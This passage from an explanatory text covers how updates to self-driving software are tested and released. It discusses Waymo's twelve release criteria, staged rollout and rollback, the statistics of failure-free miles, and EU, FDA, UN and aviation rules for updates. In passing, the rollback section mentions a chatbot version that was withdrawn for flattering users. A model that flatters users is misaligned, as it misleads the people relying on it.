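Regression tests check whether an update has broken something that used to work. They should include a fixed set of old tasks and every serious failure the company has already corrected, such as passing a stopped school bus. A better total score can hide new faults. If the old model fails 50 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 40, the new model may have fixed 35 failures and introduced 25 others. Engineers need to examine each of those 25, because one may involve a child in the road.

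Developers who repeatedly adjust a model until it passes the same tests will gradually fit the model to those tests. A separate team can keep some scenarios hidden and replace them once the developers have seen the results. The tests also have to run in a closed loop, for the same reasons that replayed drives are misleading.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has published the criteria it uses to approve new driving software. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, a review takes place before safety-relevant software updates, expansion into new areas and the introduction of new vehicle platforms. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe what the reviewers consider:

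| Criterion | What the reviewers consider |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, poor specifications and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily someone could attack the system, and the likely harm |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed a measurable check |
| Collision avoidance testing | Simulated conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
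| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scenario tests, and rates of violations per mile or per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and scooter riders |
| High severity | Scenarios likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
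| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve the remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with power to suspend the service |

The people responsible for each method write a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The company sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release before.

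The published criteria contain no numerical targets, so outsiders can't use them to check whether a release should have passed. Reviewers use judgement to combine the twelve results, because Waymo says a single total for all the risks is not currently achievable. All the reviewers, including those who test the safety case independently, work inside the company. The criteria are therefore a useful checklist for other builders, but weak evidence that Waymo applies them strictly. Waymo deployed the August 2025 release that caused cars to pass school buses, despite having a criterion on traffic rules.

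### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

When Waymo approves a release, it also decides how to deploy it. Favarò and colleagues list limits on driving conditions, a gradual rollout across the fleet, a cap on total mileage and a division of the permitted miles between cities. A company with little experience of its new model in heavy rain can allow fewer miles in the rainiest city.

Suppose a fleet drives 3 million miles a week, and an update causes a dangerous manoeuvre once every 100,000 miles. If engineers take a week to notice the fault and withdraw the update, a full release will cause about 30 such manoeuvres, while a release to 5% of the fleet will cause one or two. The smaller release also gives engineers less evidence, so a fault that occurs once in 10 million miles will probably not appear until the update is on many more cars.

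Monitoring should test the predictions that justified approval. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes checking after release whether the cars meet the metrics used in the release decision. If reviewers expected two hard stops per thousand miles and the first cars make five, the rollout should pause even if nobody has been hurt. Engineers need to choose the thresholds for pausing beforehand. A comparison fleet running the old model helps them rule out weather or traffic as the cause of the difference.

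Rollback means returning to an earlier approved version. Simplex does something similar within one control cycle. Rolling back a fleet may take hours or days, as it did when OpenAI withdrew a version of its chatbot that flattered users. A car should change its driving model only when parked, and the old model must still work with the current maps, sensors and stored memory. Engineers should therefore rehearse a rollback before they need one.

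The old version may have dangerous faults that the update fixed. If so, the company may do better to restrict where the cars drive, or stop them, until it has a corrected version.

### Why failure-free miles add up so slowly

Rare, severe failures are the hardest to rule out by testing. Suppose each mile carries the same small probability p of a failure, independently of the others. The chance of driving N miles without one is

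(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

A company can show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p per mile by driving N miles without a failure, where N is large enough that a rate of p would produce such a record no more than 5% of the time. This requires e^(−pN) ≤ 0.05, or N ≥ 3.0/p. For a rate below one failure per million miles, it takes about 3 million miles without a failure.

The US road death rate was 1.26 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023. Showing that a driverless car has a lower rate would take about 240 million miles without a death (3.0/0.0000000126). Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would be too few even if all of them had used the same software and nobody had died.

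One death raises the requirement to about 376 million miles. A car whose true death rate is half the human rate may also fail the test by bad luck, because it has only a 22% chance of completing 240 million miles without a death.

The national rate is a poor benchmark for a robotaxi that works only in cities, because it includes motorways, country roads, old cars and drunk drivers. The company needs a human rate for similar roads and conditions.

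### What happens when the model changes

Suppose the fleet that drives 3 million miles a week receives a new model every six weeks, so each version drives 18 million miles. If nobody dies, the company can show only that this version's death rate is below about 17 per 100 million miles, which is 13 times the human rate. Reaching 240 million miles would take about 18 months, by which time the company would have replaced the model 13 times.

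If the count restarts with each release, no version will ever have enough miles. If the company adds the miles from all versions together, it credits a new model with millions of miles it hasn't driven. Most developers will want something in between, and there are several arguments for carrying over part of the evidence.

An update may leave much of the system unchanged. If it alters only how the car parks, engineers can still learn something from the car's earlier record on motorways. Favarò and colleagues include data from previously approved versions that "remain behaviorally relevant and in scope". However, parts of a system can interact in unexpected ways, as they did in Waymo's school-bus fault.

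Engineers can also test the new model in simulations of past events. Waymo's predicted collision rate combines real collisions and near misses with simulations of what would have happened otherwise. Simulation makes data from past driving more useful, but the results depend on how realistically the simulated road users respond.

Less severe events provide evidence sooner. If a faulty model causes a near miss once every 100,000 miles, engineers have a 95% chance of seeing at least one within 300,000 miles. To use near misses to estimate deaths, they have to assume the ratio between the two stays the same, but an update could reduce minor bumps and still make a rare, fatal mistake more likely.

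If engineers have verified that a runtime limit prevents collisions with stationary objects under stated conditions, the proof still applies to a new policy as long as the limit is unchanged. The proof doesn't cover dangers outside those conditions, and the car may encounter those dangers more often under the new policy.

One way to combine these arguments is to give old miles less weight. With 18 million new miles and 200 million old ones at half weight, the company has the equivalent of 118 million miles. If none involved a death, the upper limit on the death rate is about 2.5 per 100 million miles, twice the human rate. But the weight of one half is a judgement, and a company in a hurry has an incentive to choose a higher weight.

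A fixed weight also hides the main danger, that the update may contain a serious new fault. Suppose the update has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would cause 10 deaths per 100 million miles. That possibility alone adds an expected 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or 40% of the human rate, no matter how many miles the old model drove safely.

A good record of past updates helps to estimate that chance, but a precise estimate takes many releases. If 20 releases in a row contained no serious new fault, the company can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of its releases contain one. Even this assumes that the next update resembles the previous ones. The strongest case for a release therefore combines the record with tests of whatever has changed, followed by a small initial rollout.

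### The rules in December 2026

Regulators differ in how much learning they allow after approval. The table compares four sets of rules and guidance:

| Rules or guidance | Learning in use | Approval in advance | Treatment of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Permitted, with controls on feedback loops | Conformity assessment, which some companies may carry out themselves | Planned changes need no new assessment, but substantial modifications do |
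| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) change control plans | Possible within an authorised plan | The FDA reviews the plan with the device | Changes within the plan need no new submission, but other significant changes generally do |
| UN vehicle regulations | No general route for cars that retrain themselves | Type approval, in countries that use it | Updates that affect the approval need an extension or a new approval |
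| European aviation guidance on machine learning | Outside its current scope | Approval of a frozen model | Retraining is a design change that needs assessment |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

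Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. A change does not count as substantial if the developer determined it in advance and described it in the technical documents for the first assessment. A developer could therefore specify in those documents that a model will adjust to each new site within stated bounds. A statement such as "The model will improve with experience" would be too vague to show which changes the assessment covered.

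The Act's requirements were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Companies should check the Act's current consolidated text for the dates that apply to them. Articles 15 and 43 do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own sectors' laws.

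The FDA's predetermined change control plans work similarly for medical devices. Congress gave them a legal basis in Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the FDA published final guidance for AI software in December 2024. A plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates and distinguishes changes made to every device from changes that adapt a device to one hospital.

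A company's plan might authorise the release of an image model retrained on scans from new machines only if the model's sensitivity stays above a stated value. The company would need a new submission if it wanted the model to diagnose a different disease.

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates for cars. A manufacturer needs an approved system for managing updates and must assess whether each one affects the vehicle's type approval. If it does, the approval authority has to act before the release. The vehicle must also be able to restore the previous software or enter a safe state after a failed installation. This requirement does not protect against a model that installs correctly but drives badly.

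Countries have six months after notification to object to a new UN Regulation, so the June 2026 rules for fully driverless systems should take effect around the start of 2027. Type approval requires each vehicle to match an approved type, which is difficult if thousands of cars each learn something different. Using a frozen model with managed updates makes compliance much easier.

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, without type approval, and federal law doesn't require them to get approval for each driving update. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall afterwards, as it did with Waymo's school-bus fault.

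Aviation is the most cautious of these fields. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that engineers train offline and freeze before approval. It does not offer a way to certify an aircraft that keeps learning in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates AI that stays fixed in operation ("learned") from AI that changes ("learning") because the two need different kinds of safety assurance.

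Runtime limits may eventually help learning systems gain approval. Hobbs and colleagues describe a standard for unmanned aircraft from ASTM, an international standards body. Under it, a monitor and recovery functions limit the behaviour of complex software. Such a standard can support an application for approval, but it does not by itself permit the software to learn in service.
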